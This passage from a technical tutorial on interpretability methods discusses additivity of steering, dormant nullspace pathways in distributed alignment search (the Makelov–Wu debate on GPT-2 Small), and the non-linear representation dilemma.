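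Suppose steering feature 1 raises a sentiment score by 3 and a domain score by 1, while steering feature 2 raises sentiment by 0.5 and domain by 2. If steering both raises sentiment by 3.5 and domain by 3, their effects add exactly, but each feature still changes both scores.

If steering adds the vectors d₁ and d₂ to the activation, a linear readout r always changes by r·d₁ + r·d₂, whatever the angle between the vectors and however many concepts each one affects. An R² near 1 therefore shows that the later layers responded almost linearly to the steering. Additivity was almost guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders because the researchers trained them on the last layer, where they also measured the effects with linear probes.

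### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce exactly the right output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third carries x to the output.

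Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, even though this direction has no component along the third unit. The copy takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and writes half of it into the second.

Overlapping codes can lead DAS to directions that include a dimension in which real activations never vary. In the two-direction code, no single direction in the plane of u and v can replace a and leave b unchanged. If later layers read a and b exactly, DAS can succeed with one direction only by also using such a dimension.

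Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gives something to. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which name came first, once in the hidden units of an MLP (a small network inside each transformer layer) and once in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions, the nullspace of its output weights, have no effect on the rest of the model.

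The table shows how much each copy reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average, which was the aim.

| What the researchers copied | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
| DAS direction without its nullspace part | 14% | 128% |

Replacing the activation along one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although copying the whole MLP activation did not change the output in the intended way. Removing the direction's nullspace part eliminated most of the effect, which suggests that it relied on a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal.

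Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Real activations vary in directions that the next weights map to zero, so an accurate description of how the network represents a variable may include them. They apply the nullspace test to the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the signal. Removing the nullspace part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

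That counterexample works only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define copying along a direction with a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes the illusion. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the suspicious direction, because with a single output every direction has the same part outside the nullspace. This small network therefore can't be used to tell whether the test works.

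Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Copying the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find the variable. The model's preference for a name can also fall by a large proportion without changing any answers. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves an already tiny preference. Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection about how few answers changed, arguing that several components often share a task, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

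Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on a single pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair may do no more than make the model return that pair's answer. DAS, like any trained method, needs many training pairs and separate test pairs.

The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues' own DAS experiments found information about the name's position in the residual stream, with about 70 per cent accuracy, but almost none in the MLP. A researcher can guard against the problem by comparing a learned direction with the whole activation it belongs to and checking how much of its effect depends on the nullspace.

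### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation and copies some of the rotated coordinates. The rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted maps, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. A perfect match then provides no information about the network.

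A flexible map can replace one variable even when the code doesn't represent the variables separately. In the joint disc code, a nonlinear map can read "large" from the source activation and "dim" from the base activation, then look up the activation of a large, dim disc, (0, 0, 1, 0). Every output is then correct, including the XOR that the linear copy got wrong. Such a map can replace size alone in any code that gives each combination a different activation, so its success doesn't show whether the code is joint or factored.

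Testing on new inputs, as RAVEL does with unseen cities, can expose a map that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to do part of the computation itself. Requiring the map to be linear limits how much of the computation it can do, but the test may then miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly. Without the linear restriction, there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that Sutter and colleagues call the "non-linear representation dilemma". The result of an interchange intervention therefore depends on an assumption about how the network encodes its variables, and the intervention does not test that assumption.
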